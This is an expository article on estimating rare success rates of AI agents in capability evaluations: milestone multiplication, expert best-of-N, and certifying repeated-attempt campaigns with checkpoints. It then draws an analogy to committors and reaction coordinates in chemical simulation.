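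Steps that an agent can take in any order cause the same problem. If a task has three independent parts and an agent always completes all of them, choosing each of the six possible orders equally often, it follows the listed order in one run out of six. A method that requires that order would estimate a success rate of 17% for an agent that never fails. Højmark and colleagues give the examples of solving a crossword and debugging a large codebase, where an agent might reasonably start with any of several bugs. They expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

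### Asking an expert to choose the next step

Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-*N*, for tasks where an agent can't even get from one milestone to the next. At each step, the model generates *N* possible next messages. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigned them, and a human expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. An agent that needs more help from the expert should be less likely to finish the task alone.

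The method measures the expert's help in bits, a unit of information. Picking the option in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, so the first option counts as 1 bit, the second about 2.6, the third about 3.6 and the sixteenth about 8.1. The evaluator converts a total of *b* bits into a probability by calculating 2⁻ᵇ, which is the same as multiplying together a factor of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for every choice. The factors for successive positions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as prior probabilities for the position of the first useful option.

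The largest possible factor is 1/2, which drives the estimates down. If every option at a step would make progress, the agent needs no help and the factor should be 1, but the formula still counts one bit of help, making the factor 1/2. Over ten such steps, the estimate for an agent that can't go wrong falls to 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with three expert-guided runs per task and 16 options at each step. Every estimate was below the success rate under outcome grading, usually far below. On the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the agent's success rate was 91%. In "double then double", the agent only has to submit 1 and keep doubling it. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave 0.4%, which is what eight first-place choices would produce (1/256). The researchers left failed expert runs out of the averages. Including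 them as zeros would not have raised the estimates.

The formula's error is proportionally smaller at hard steps. If half of all possible options would make progress, and their order in the list is unrelated to their quality, the average factor is about 0.31 when it should be 0.5. If only one option in ten would make progress, the average factor is about 0.08 when it should be 0.1. Most of the error therefore comes from easy steps, and a long task may have hundreds of them. In the experiment, the expert method came closest on the hardest task, agent script. It estimated a success rate of 0.8% and the milestone method estimated 0.1%, while the agent's success rate was 3%. This is weak evidence that the expert method is better for rare successes, because it comes from only one task with three successes.

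No later correction can turn the bits into reliable probabilities. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an easy task with a low bit count and a hard task with a high one. An evaluator could add trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", until both tasks had the same count. The easy task would still be easy, so the same number of bits would have to correspond to two very different success rates.

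The expert method needs no predefined milestones, and it can bring out behavior that the agent would very rarely show unaided. But an expert must read several options at every step, which makes the method much harder to use at scale.

### Correcting for help properly

Højmark and colleagues compare expert best-of-*N* to importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare probabilities. In importance sampling, the evaluator changes the sampling so that the rare event happens more often, then corrects for this change by weighting each result by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the original system and *q* its probability under the changed one. The expert method instead uses 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) as the weight, whatever the real probabilities are.

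Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used the correct weights with language models. They adjusted a model's parameters until it produced a chosen rare output more often, then used the original and altered models to calculate *p* and *q*. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of output, some with a probability of one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation for the rarest events, those with probabilities below one in ten million.

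The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The largest model in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of generated text, not long tasks with tools. Yang and colleagues explain that an output's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates one at a time. Small differences at each token can therefore make the estimate very unstable over a long output.

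They also describe a problem much like that of the unlisted route. If the altered model rarely produces some of the outputs that count as the event, the estimate can be badly wrong even though the event now appears often in the samples, because correct weights can't account for a kind of success that was never sampled.

### Evidence since 2024

The ten-task experiment is small for the conclusions drawn from it. The tasks had two to eight milestones and a limit of 30 messages. The agent succeeded at least 25% of the time on nine of the ten, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare successes, for which evaluators most need the milestone method. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have favored the method. Even so, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues were still citing the experiment in October 2026 as evidence that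 milestone estimates can be too low.

Newer studies test parts of the reasoning behind the method without repeating the comparison. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt simulated security tasks with checkpoints. One task was meant to show what an agent does when its preferred approach gives an unclear result twice. The agents generally switched to another approach after the first unclear result, so none of the 20 runs reached the checkpoint for the second, but 18 still completed the task. Shao and colleagues didn't multiply checkpoint rates, but an evaluator who did so with that checkpoint included would have estimated a success rate of zero, when the actual rate was 90%.

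Multiplying success rates is better justified when the researchers prescribe the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Every agent received the same strategy, so each step had a known starting position and one known correct answer. The researchers could measure the success rate on a random sample of steps and use it to predict the success and cost of the full run before running it. The error rate per step also stayed stable as they added disks.

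Even with a single route, multiplying many milestone success rates gives an accurate estimate only if each rate is very accurate. If each of ten measured rates is 10% too low, the final estimate will be 65% too low.

The factors can also change sharply from one model to the next. In another task, Shao and colleagues had agents find a generated value, complete a series of other actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 97.6% of the runs in which it found the value. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 36.1% of such runs, although it was much better at finding the value. With a neutral message that gave no useful guidance, the newer model found the value in 98.9% of runs, compared with 65.5% for the older one.

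Gemini 3.7 Flash completed the task in 44% of those runs. An evaluator who saved money by testing it only on the first part and reusing the older model's success rate for the rest would have estimated 0.989 × 0.976, or about 97%. This time the estimate is far too high, and the only way to avoid the error is to measure every factor again for each new model.

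## Prepared starting points, saved progress and repeated attempts

The milestone method estimates the chance of completing a task in one run. Outside a test, an agent may get many tries and may keep some of its progress after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a series of attempts a campaign, and they analyzed what an evaluator can infer about one from a record of failures. They call a record with no successes at any milestone a clean sheet.

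Even when an agent passes every milestone, each run that starts from a prepared state, as in the milestone method, shows only how one attempt at one milestone went. To draw conclusions about a whole campaign, the evaluator also has to know what the agent loses when it fails, and assume that the prepared states are a fair substitute for the ones the agent would reach by itself.

### What a failure erases

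In the model, a task has *k* milestones that the agent must pass in order, and the agent has at most *B* attempts, each at a single milestone. If an attempt succeeds, the agent moves on to the next milestone. If it fails, the agent goes back to its checkpoint, the last point at which its progress was saved.

Under full reset, the agent has no checkpoints and returns to the start after every failure. Full retention adds a checkpoint after every milestone, so the agent loses only the failed attempt. Many tasks fall between the two.

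Suppose every attempt succeeds independently with the same small probability *p*. Under full reset, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at about *B* different points in the campaign and has probability *p*^*k* at each of them, so the chance of completing the task is about

*B* × *p*^*k*.

Under full retention, the successes can be scattered through the campaign. There are about *B*^*k*/*k*! ways to choose which *k* of the *B* attempts succeed, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The chance of completion is then about

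(*B* × *p*)^*k*/*k*!.

These approximations hold only when the budget is large and completion is unlikely. Under full retention, *B* × *p* must also be small. Within that range, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset and, with four milestones, multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

The table gives the chance of completing four milestones if the agent passes each one in 1% of attempts, calculated without the approximations.

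| What the agent keeps after a failure | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Its progress up to the second milestone, once passed | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Every milestone it has passed | 1.8% | 99% |

With 1,000 attempts, the same agent is either almost certain to finish or has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, depending only on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. An evaluator therefore needs to know the task well enough to tell which case applies. An agent that has set up a server or acquired money usually still has it after failing at the next step, but if one mistake ruins the whole process, the agent has to start again from the beginning.

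Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also derived upper bounds that don't require the attempts to be independent. The bounds cover agents that adapt, remember earlier attempts or take advice from a user, as long as no attempt's chance of success exceeds the rate assumed for its milestone. Like the milestone method, they assume that the agent doesn't skip milestones or take unlisted routes.

### What forty failures certify

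The researchers applied their bounds to the results that Phuong and colleagues published for the "Implement paper" task, which included ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts a campaign could include while still allowing the evaluator to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the campaign's chance of success was at most 1%.

The calculation starts with all the combinations of success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. Among these combinations, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the four rates are equal. The common rate then solves

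(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.088.

In a campaign of *B* attempts, a streak of four successes can begin on any of the first *B* − 3 attempts. Under full reset, the chance of completion is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴, which is below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

This bound is slightly too cautious because it counts every attempt as a possible start of a winning streak. An agent that has just passed the first milestone is already partway through a streak, and if it then fails, it has used more than one attempt. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, the risk exceeds 1% for some plausible success rates.

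If the agent keeps all its progress, evaluators can use the same record of 40 failed attempts to certify a campaign of only 10 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues repeated the calculation for other sets of attempts with no successes. All the budgets below are for a risk of at most 1% at 97.5% confidence, and the full-reset figures come from the simpler bound.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified under full retention |
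|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. This allows about 15 times as many attempts under full reset with four milestones, but only about twice as many under full retention.

The last row deserves suspicion. Ten failures at each of six milestones certify over 1,300 times as many attempts under full reset as ten failures at each of four, although the evaluator has done only 20 more runs. The gain is real if the agent has to pass all six in an unbroken streak, but if two of the milestones are unnecessary, it comes from describing the task incorrectly.

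### Why the one-in-2,700 bound answers a different question

Phuong and colleagues' own limit of 1 in 2,700, based on the same forty failures, applies to a single complete trial, from the start of the task until the agent finishes or fails. If the chance were exactly 1 in 2,700, 27 independent trials would bring the total risk to about 1%.

The single-trial figure is even less informative if progress survives a failure. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, the highest common rate consistent with the record, would complete the task in about one trial in 16,600. It would need about 18,000 attempts on average to finish under full reset, but only 45 under full retention. An agent that is very unlikely to succeed in one trial can therefore be almost certain to succeed in a fairly short campaign if its progress is saved.

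The bounds are also different kinds of statistical statement. The one in 2,700 is the upper end of a Bayesian credible interval, so an evaluator who accepts its starting assumption should be 97.5% sure that the true chance is lower. The campaign certificate is a confidence statement, which limits the procedure's error rate. If the campaign's true risk is above 1%, the procedure will wrongly certify it less than 2.5% of the time, whatever the success rates are. The lower figure of 1 in 16,600 therefore doesn't show that the certificate rests on better evidence, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the two bounds.

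Their guarantee also requires the evaluator to choose the rule and the number of runs before seeing any results. The rule certifies nothing if the agent passes a milestone even once. The researchers had to assume that the ten runs per milestone in the published record were fixed in advance.

### Where more test runs help

To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 across a campaign of a million attempts at four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. No evaluator could collect 16 million failures with expensive agent runs. For rare risks, as the number of attempts in the campaign grows, the number of failures needed rises with its fourth root under full reset and in direct proportion to it under full retention.

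Checkpoints also change which milestones are worth testing. Suppose a task has three milestones, then a checkpoint, then a fourth milestone, and the agent passes each milestone in 1% of attempts. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the fourth milestone if it reaches the checkpoint early enough, because it needs only about 100 tries on average. But it has only about a 1% chance of passing the first three in a row at any point in the campaign. An evaluator therefore learns little about the risk from failures at the fourth milestone, because retrying will overcome a low success rate there.

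Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that this is a general rule for rare risks. The most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones in the stretches that stay hard and gives almost none to the rest. A milestone can also fall between these extremes. In the example, with 200 attempts in total, the last milestone should get roughly half as many runs as each of the other three. Ten runs at every milestone, as in the published record, makes sense only when the evaluator expects every part of the task to remain hard.

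Steps that always succeed matter too, because an agent under full reset uses up budget repeating them after each failure. In a six-step example with three such steps, accounting for this reduces the number of failures needed to certify 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

### From prepared states to real ones

All these certificates depend on what the researchers call the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next milestone must be no higher than its success rate from the evaluator's prepared state. The test runs can't confirm this, because they all start from the prepared states.

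A prepared state includes the necessary files and a record of earlier messages, commands and results for the agent to work from. The evaluator has to decide what to put in that record. Phuong and colleagues used a reference solution written by people, which leaves out the agent's own habits and mistakes. Højmark and colleagues kept these by continuing the agent's successful runs, but this method limits the evaluator to the successes the agent happened to have.

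In the researchers' agent script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Continuing from those solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, this change alone raised the estimate about 40-fold, to 4.3%. The full runs produced only one success, which is too few to show which estimate was more accurate.

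A prepared starting point can help an agent by leaving out the mistakes it would have made on the way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of earlier mistakes using a very simple task, in which language models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were also affected. A model that starts from an error-free reference history may therefore do better than it would after making its own errors.

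The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, but given the result for reasoning models, a clean history may not help every agent.

A reference solution can also show the agent how to proceed. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or act as agents. They gave each model the opening steps of another model's attempt at a software repair and let it continue. With three opening steps instead of none, the success rate on 100 tasks rose from 24% to 33% for one model and from 28% to 42% for another.

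Much of that gain may have come from showing the models how to use the tools, which a trained agent already knows. Using openings from a different source changed the results by no more than three percentage points, but some of the longer openings the researchers tried revealed parts of the solution. This problem is worse for an evaluator who prepares a state late in a task, because that state has to contain the results of all the earlier work. The format of the history also affected the results. One model solved 33% of the tasks when the history mixed two text formats, Markdown and XML, but only 4% when it was in another, JSON.

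A prepared state can also leave out things the agent would have learned by doing the earlier work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports on coding agents that took over unfinished tasks from other agents. Some successors received only the files and had to rediscover what the first agent had changed, tested and observed. Others also received a log or notes of what the first agent had done. In repeated trials with Qwen models, the log or notes reduced the median number of actions and other events in a successor's run by 43% to 59%.

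The context produced a smaller and inconsistent increase in the share of tasks solved. Withholding it could matter more in a capability test that limits the number of actions, because an agent might use them up rediscovering the same information. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, also found that the value of a handover record depends on the model. In 1,039 tasks, a structured record helped all six models find relevant evidence in the files, but it helped most, not all, of them continue the work better.

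For a certificate, understating the agent's ability is a more serious error than overstating it. If the prepared state helps the agent, its measured success rate is higher than it would be in a real campaign. The certificate remains valid, though the evaluator may overestimate the danger. If the prepared state withholds something useful, the agent may fail at a milestone it could pass in reality, and that failure gives false reassurance. Failure in the test is also falsely reassuring if the agent would improve over a real campaign by learning from failed attempts.

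Small errors in the milestone rates compound here too. If the real success rate at each of the four milestones were 1.5 times the highest rate consistent with the record, the 1% bound under full reset would rise to about 5%, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

### A cause shared by several milestones

Even if measured success rates are exactly right on average, the risk estimated from them can still be wrong. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a single hidden condition decides a whole campaign: every attempt succeeds if the condition holds, which happens with probability *r*, and every attempt fails otherwise. The condition might be, for instance, whether the agent settles on a workable plan at the start.

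An evaluator who tests two milestones separately, with a fresh campaign for each run, finds a success rate of *r* at both. Multiplying these rates gives *r*² for the chance of passing both milestones in two attempts. The true chance is *r*, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If *r* is 1%, the evaluator's estimate is 0.01%, a factor of 100 too low.

The example breaks the transport assumption even though both measured rates are correct. The assumption limits the chance of success after every possible history, and here the chance after one success is 100%. Tests from a scripted starting point can't reveal this, because each new run draws the hidden condition again. Continuing the agent's own successful runs could preserve the shared cause, but only if that cause is part of the saved run, such as the agent's plan.

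If a shared cause of this kind applied to the published record, dividing the task would bring no benefit. All forty failures would test the same condition and show only that *r* is below 8.8%. The chance of completing all four milestones could then be as high as 8.8%, the same limit that forty failed attempts at the whole task would give. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to a matching result from software reliability, published by Bishop and Povyakalo in 2020. If a system fails only when all its components fail, testing the components separately proves no more than testing the whole system, unless one can rule out that they fail together.

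A shared cause can also make the independent model overstate risk. With two milestones, full retention and *r* = 1%, an evaluator who assumes independent attempts calculates a risk above 1% for any campaign of 16 or more attempts, and the figure approaches 100% as the campaign grows. If one hidden condition decides everything, the true risk stays at 1% however often the agent tries, because repeating the attempt never changes the outcome.

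## Reaction coordinates and the committor in chemistry

Two runs that have passed the same milestone can have very different chances of finishing if the outcome depends on something the milestones don't record. Chemists face the same problem when they simulate rare jumps from one stable state, A, to another, B. For example, an unfolded protein might fold, or a sodium ion and a chloride ion touching in water might separate.

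The wait for such a jump can be much longer than a simulation. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, estimate that simulations can easily cover a few hundred nanoseconds, while biologically important protein motions take milliseconds to hours. Even one millisecond is thousands of times longer than such a simulation.

A simulation also tracks the position of every atom, and a protein may have tens of thousands, far more than anyone can follow. Chemists would like to replace those positions with one number that shows how far the jump has progressed.

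### Why distinguishing A from B is not enough

A collective variable is a quantity computed from the positions of many atoms, such as the number of atoms in a growing crystal. Chemists also use the term for simpler quantities, such as the distance between two atoms or the angle of a bond. To study a collective variable *X*, they measure how often each value occurs in a simulation, *P*(*X*), and convert this into a free energy:

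*F*(*X*) = −*k*T ln *P*(*X*),

where *T* is the temperature and *k*, Boltzmann's constant, converts temperature into energy. Common values of *X* have a low free energy and rare values a high one. If *X* differs between A and B, the graph normally has two valleys with a hump between them, because the system seldom spends time in between.

We can treat *X* as a measure of progress, and the top of the hump as the point where the jump could go either way, only if *X* is a good reaction coordinate, meaning a variable that tracks the path from A to B. The graph alone can't show whether *X* meets that condition.

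Suppose a ridge runs diagonally between two villages, one to the west and one to the east. Longitude distinguishes the villages, but two hikers at the same longitude can be on opposite sides of the ridge if one is further north. One only has to walk downhill to reach the eastern village, while the other still has to climb the ridge.

Chemists first developed reaction coordinates for small molecules, where the choice of coordinate was often obvious because only one thing changed much, such as the length of a bond. Ma and Li call it an "extraordinarily bold hypothesis" that a few coordinates are enough for a protein.

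### Defining and estimating the committor

The committor is the probability of reaching B before A from a given state. Chemists write it as p_B(*r*), where *r* is the positions of all the atoms. It is 0 in A and 1 in B.

To estimate the committor at atomic positions *r*, a chemist runs many simulations from *r*, each with new random momenta (mass times velocity) drawn from the distribution for the system's temperature. Each run stops when the system reaches A or B. The estimate is the share of runs that reach B first, so if 63 of 100 do, it is 0.63.

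With *N* runs, the standard error of the estimate of p_B is √(p_B(1 − p_B)/*N*). For 100 runs this is at most 0.05, and halving that limit takes 400 runs. Ma and Li describe 50 to 100 runs per state as typical, because of the computation required.

The method works best for states partway between A and B, from which runs soon end in one or the other. For a state just outside A, the committor might be one in a million, so a hundred runs would almost certainly all return to A and give an estimate of zero. An evaluator whose agent fails every attempt at a long task also gets an estimate of zero.

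States with p_B = 1/2 make up the transition state. A system with a lower committor is more likely to fall back to A, and one with a higher committor is more likely to go on to B, so these states form the boundary between the two. In the village example, they are the ridge line. This definition depends only on where the simulated runs end up, so it doesn't require choosing the right variable first. Despite the singular name, the transition state usually includes a great many arrangements of the atoms.

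Averaging over random momenta discards some information. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* explains that this matters little when the barrier is broad and collisions quickly randomize the momenta, as in most of the biological processes for which researchers have learned committors. Many chemical reactions have steep, narrow barriers, and the outcome can then depend on the atoms' speed and direction when they reach the barrier. Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, adds that a system crossing the p_B = 1/2 boundary towards B may cross back, perhaps several times, which makes reaction rates harder to calculate.

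### From recombining ions to folding proteins

Ma and Li trace the committor to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on ion recombination. Onsager asked whether two oppositely charged ions, attracted to each other but jostled by random collisions, would recombine or escape. His theory treated the surrounding medium as uniform, so with no external electric field, the probability of escape depended only on the distance between the ions.

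In 1978 van Kampen generalized the idea to random processes that move between two stable states and whose next step depends only on their current state. He used the term "splitting probability" for the probability of reaching one state before the other. Pratt and Ryter later used this probability to define the transition state.

Du, Pande and Grosberg applied the idea to protein folding in 1998, using simulations of a short, simplified chain. They used the term "transmission coefficient" for the probability that the chain would fold before it unfolded, and tested how closely simpler measures of progress followed it. One of these measures was the number of native contacts, the pairs of units that touch in the folded chain. Counting them is much like counting milestones, since a chain with more of these contacts looks closer to being folded.

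Du and colleagues found that neither the number of native contacts nor the lengths of the loops in the chain closely matched the probability of folding. They concluded that these measures could not adequately describe how folding proceeds over time.

Later researchers applied the method to more realistic proteins. Snow and Pande (2006), in *Kinetic Definition of Protein Folding Transition State Ensembles and Reaction Coordinates*, found four folding transitions in a protein of 39 amino acids. They estimated the committor for 500 arrangements of the protein along each transition and picked out those with values near 1/2. They then repeated the estimates for all 2,000 arrangements at 82 °C, and the probabilities changed only slightly.

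### A two-dimensional example

A variable can separate A from B perfectly and still predict poorly what happens next. In a made-up system, for example, *x* is 0 in A and 10 in B. When *x* is 5, a second variable, *y*, can be 1, 2 or 3, and the system moves at random from there.

| *y*, when *x* = 5 | Next move | Committor | Share of states with *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%: back to A; 10%: *y* becomes 2 | 0.05 | 5/11 |
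| 2 | 50%: *y* becomes 1; 50%: *y* becomes 3 | 0.50 | 1/11 |
| 3 | 90%: on to B; 10%: *y* becomes 2 | 0.95 | 5/11 |

Writing *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the committors at the three values of *y*, the moves in the table give

*p*₁ = 0.1*p*₂, *p*₂ = 0.5*p*₁ + 0.5*p*₃, *p*₃ = 0.9 + 0.1*p*₂.

The solution is 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. The shares in the last column follow from the rule that, in equilibrium, each move is as frequent as its reverse. If every move takes the same time, the system is at *y* = 1 five times as often as at *y* = 2, because it moves from 1 to 2 in 10% of cases and from 2 to 1 in 50%. The same reasoning applies to *y* = 3.

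Among the states with *x* = 5, only those with *y* = 2 belong to the transition state, and the outcome is almost settled in 10 of 11. The whole set looks like the transition state because its average committor is exactly 1/2.

The average is also wrong for systems coming from A, which matter most to someone waiting for a jump. These systems can enter *x* = 5 only at *y* = 1, where the chance of reaching B is 5%. An estimate of 50%, based only on being halfway along *x*, would be ten times the true value, and taking *y* into account as well removes this error.

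*Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (Liang, Díaz Leines and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case of this kind, in simulations of 6,912 atoms of a molten nickel-aluminum alloy in which a crystal was starting to form. The obvious measure of progress is the number of atoms in the largest solid cluster. On average, clusters of 427 atoms were equally likely to melt or to keep growing (a committor of 1/2). But when the researchers started 100 runs from each of 100 states with clusters of this size, the states' committors were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

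Clusters of the same size differed in how ordered their crystal structure was and how regularly their nickel and aluminum atoms alternated. Liang and colleagues found that a good reaction coordinate for this alloy needed to include both properties as well as size, although size alone had been enough for some simpler materials.

### Collecting transitions without a coordinate

Many methods for speeding up the simulation of rare events require the user to choose a reaction coordinate in advance. According to *Transition Path Sampling as Markov Chain Monte Carlo of Trajectories* (2021), finding that coordinate is the central difficulty. Transition path sampling avoids this difficulty because the user has to define states A and B but doesn't need to know what lies between them.

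The method starts with one simulated path from A to B, perhaps taken from a high-temperature run. The program picks a random moment on this path, slightly changes the atoms' momenta, and simulates forward and backward in time from there. If the new path still connects A and B, the program normally keeps it and uses it to generate the next one. If not, the program discards it and tries again with the old path.

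After many repetitions, the chemist has a large collection of transitions without having simulated the long waits between them. Because each path is a modified copy of an earlier one, the program may take a long time to find a very different route. But the collection isn't limited to transitions that look orderly along a variable the chemist chose beforehand. The chemist can estimate the committor for states along the paths and look for the variables that determine its value. In the late 1990s and 2000, David Chandler's group did this for two systems in which the right coordinate had seemed obvious.

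### Ions separating in water

The obvious reaction coordinate for a sodium ion and a chloride ion separating in water is the distance between them. Geissler, Dellago and Chandler tested it in 1999 by holding the distance near the top of the free-energy barrier and measuring the committor for many arrangements of the surrounding water, according to *Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation and interpretable analysis* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2025).

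Most of these states had committors near 0 or 1, whereas most would have been near 1/2 if distance were a good reaction coordinate. Although the ions were the same distance apart in every state, in some states they were almost certain to come back together and in others almost certain to separate.

States with committors near 0 mostly had five water molecules around the sodium ion, and those with committors near 1 mostly had six. The water around the chloride ion hardly differed. This suggests that a sixth water molecule has to move in beside the sodium ion for the pair to separate, and the distance between the ions doesn't show whether it has.

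Geissler and colleagues also found that the transition states covered a broad range of distances between the ions, so no single distance could mark the boundary. A standard theory that used distance as the coordinate predicted that the ions would stay in contact for about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but in the simulations they stayed together for about 20. The researchers attributed the difference to free-energy barriers in the water that the calculation had left out, and rejected the explanation that random collisions with the water were slowing the ions down.

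The first figure in their paper showed how a bad coordinate can mislead. Bowman, Cox and colleagues (2023) recall in *Remembering the work of Phillip L. Geissler* that Geissler repeatedly drew the same picture for students.

Later studies looked for the missing variables. Ballard and Dellago held nearby water molecules in place along with the ions. As they extended the fixed region from the first layer of water to the third, the committors clustered more tightly around 1/2, so water well beyond the ions' immediate neighbors also affects the outcome. Mullen, Shea and Peters calculated 71 candidate variables and tested combinations of up to three. Two important variables were the density of water between the ions and the number of water molecules attached to both ions.

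### Alanine dipeptide

Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule that chemists use as a model of a protein's backbone. Two angles, φ and ψ, describe how the backbone twists on either side of its central carbon atom. Chemists define the molecule's stable shapes by these angles, so the pair seemed a natural reaction coordinate for changes between them.

Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler used committors to test this in 2000. For one change of shape in a vacuum, they found that φ and ψ were not enough to determine the committor. As Ma and Li recount, the variables that mattered were φ and a third angle, θ₁, which measures the twist about a neighboring bond. ψ helps distinguish the two stable shapes, but it was not part of the reaction coordinate. The importance of θ₁ went unexplained for more than 15 years.

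For another change of shape, this time in water, no set of variables describing only the molecule could determine the committor. The water was again part of the reaction coordinate, but Chandler's group could not work out which of the water's properties mattered.

In 2005, Ma and Dinner found the missing property, which was the torque, or twisting force, that all the water molecules in the simulation together exerted on the dipeptide. They calculated committors for a training set of states and had a program search a large pool of variables for combinations that predicted the committors. Nobody had guessed the torque, though it made physical sense once they found it.

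Even in such a small molecule, experts who could see the position of every atom had chosen the wrong variables. The angles they chose, φ and ψ, describe the stable shapes very well but are a poor guide to the transitions between them.

### Why chemists still look for other variables

The committor is the probability that the system will reach B before A, so nothing else computed from the atoms' positions can predict that outcome better. It also gives a single scale for comparing states that look quite different. Two states with a committor of 0.3 are equally likely to reach B first, even if the ions are far apart in one and close together in the other.

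Liang and colleagues note that chemists often call the committor the perfect reaction coordinate for this reason. But Ruoff points out that the committor, as the probability of reaching B first, doesn't show how long the system will take, so calculating a rate requires more information.

The committor's main practical drawback is the amount of simulation it requires. A chemist can read the distance between two ions from a single snapshot, but needs about a hundred simulations to estimate one committor value. Okada and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each of 7,600 states of the sodium-chloride pair, or 760,000 in total. Each lasted only 1 picosecond, but together they covered 760 nanoseconds. An ion pair takes about 20 picoseconds to separate, so that was enough time to observe tens of thousands of separations. For this fairly frequent event, mapping the committor took much more simulation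 than observing the event. *Data-driven reaction coordinate discovery in overdamped and non-conservative systems* describes a coordinate based on particle positions as "vastly cheaper to compute" than the committor.

The committor also doesn't explain why a reaction proceeds or fails. In the ion study, it distinguished ion pairs that were about to separate from those that were not, but the researchers had to examine the water to find out why they differed. A chemist who wants to know what drives a reaction, or how to speed it up, needs variables with a physical meaning. Researchers therefore use the committor to judge candidate variables. The histogram test, for instance, checks whether states with the same value of a variable also have the same committor.

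Machine learning has reduced the guesswork in finding such variables. Okada and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the committor from 1,296 descriptions of how the water was arranged around the ions. It explained about 77% of the variation in states held back from training. The angles between water molecules around the sodium ion contributed most to the predictions, which fits the earlier finding that the water there matters most.

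Jung and colleagues extended this kind of learning in 2023 by combining it with transition path sampling. *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning* (2026) describes how their program, AIMMD, estimates the committor while it is still collecting paths and also produces a reaction coordinate that people can interpret. For ions in water, this coordinate was an explicit formula in a few variables, including the arrangement of water around the positive ion. Evaluating such a formula for a new state takes very little computation, but the formula is an approximation that chemists have to check against directly measured committors.

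## How chemists test a reaction coordinate

The histogram test checks whether all states with the same value of a proposed reaction coordinate also have the same committor, the probability of reaching B before A. It has four steps:

1. Fix the coordinate at its transition value, where the system should be equally likely to go either way.
2. Collect many states with that value, letting everything else about the system vary as it normally would.
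3. Estimate each state's committor by running many simulations from it.
4. Plot the estimates as a histogram.

A good coordinate gives a narrow peak at 1/2. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) treats the width of the distribution as a measure of the coordinate's quality. The worst result is two peaks near 0 and 1, which means the outcome is already settled in almost every state but the coordinate doesn't show which outcome. A flat histogram is a milder failure. In *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2022), Leitold, Mundy and colleagues got a fairly flat histogram from 170 states of a reaction in which a chloride ion displaces the chlorine in methyl chloride. They called it far from ideal but much better than two peaks.

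A narrow peak in the wrong place, such as 0.75, means that the states resemble each other but the chemist has put the transition at the wrong value of the coordinate.

### Why an average of 1/2 proves nothing

Checking that the committors average 1/2 is no substitute for examining their histogram. Ma and Li repeat a warning from Chandler's group that even a perfectly flat distribution has this average.

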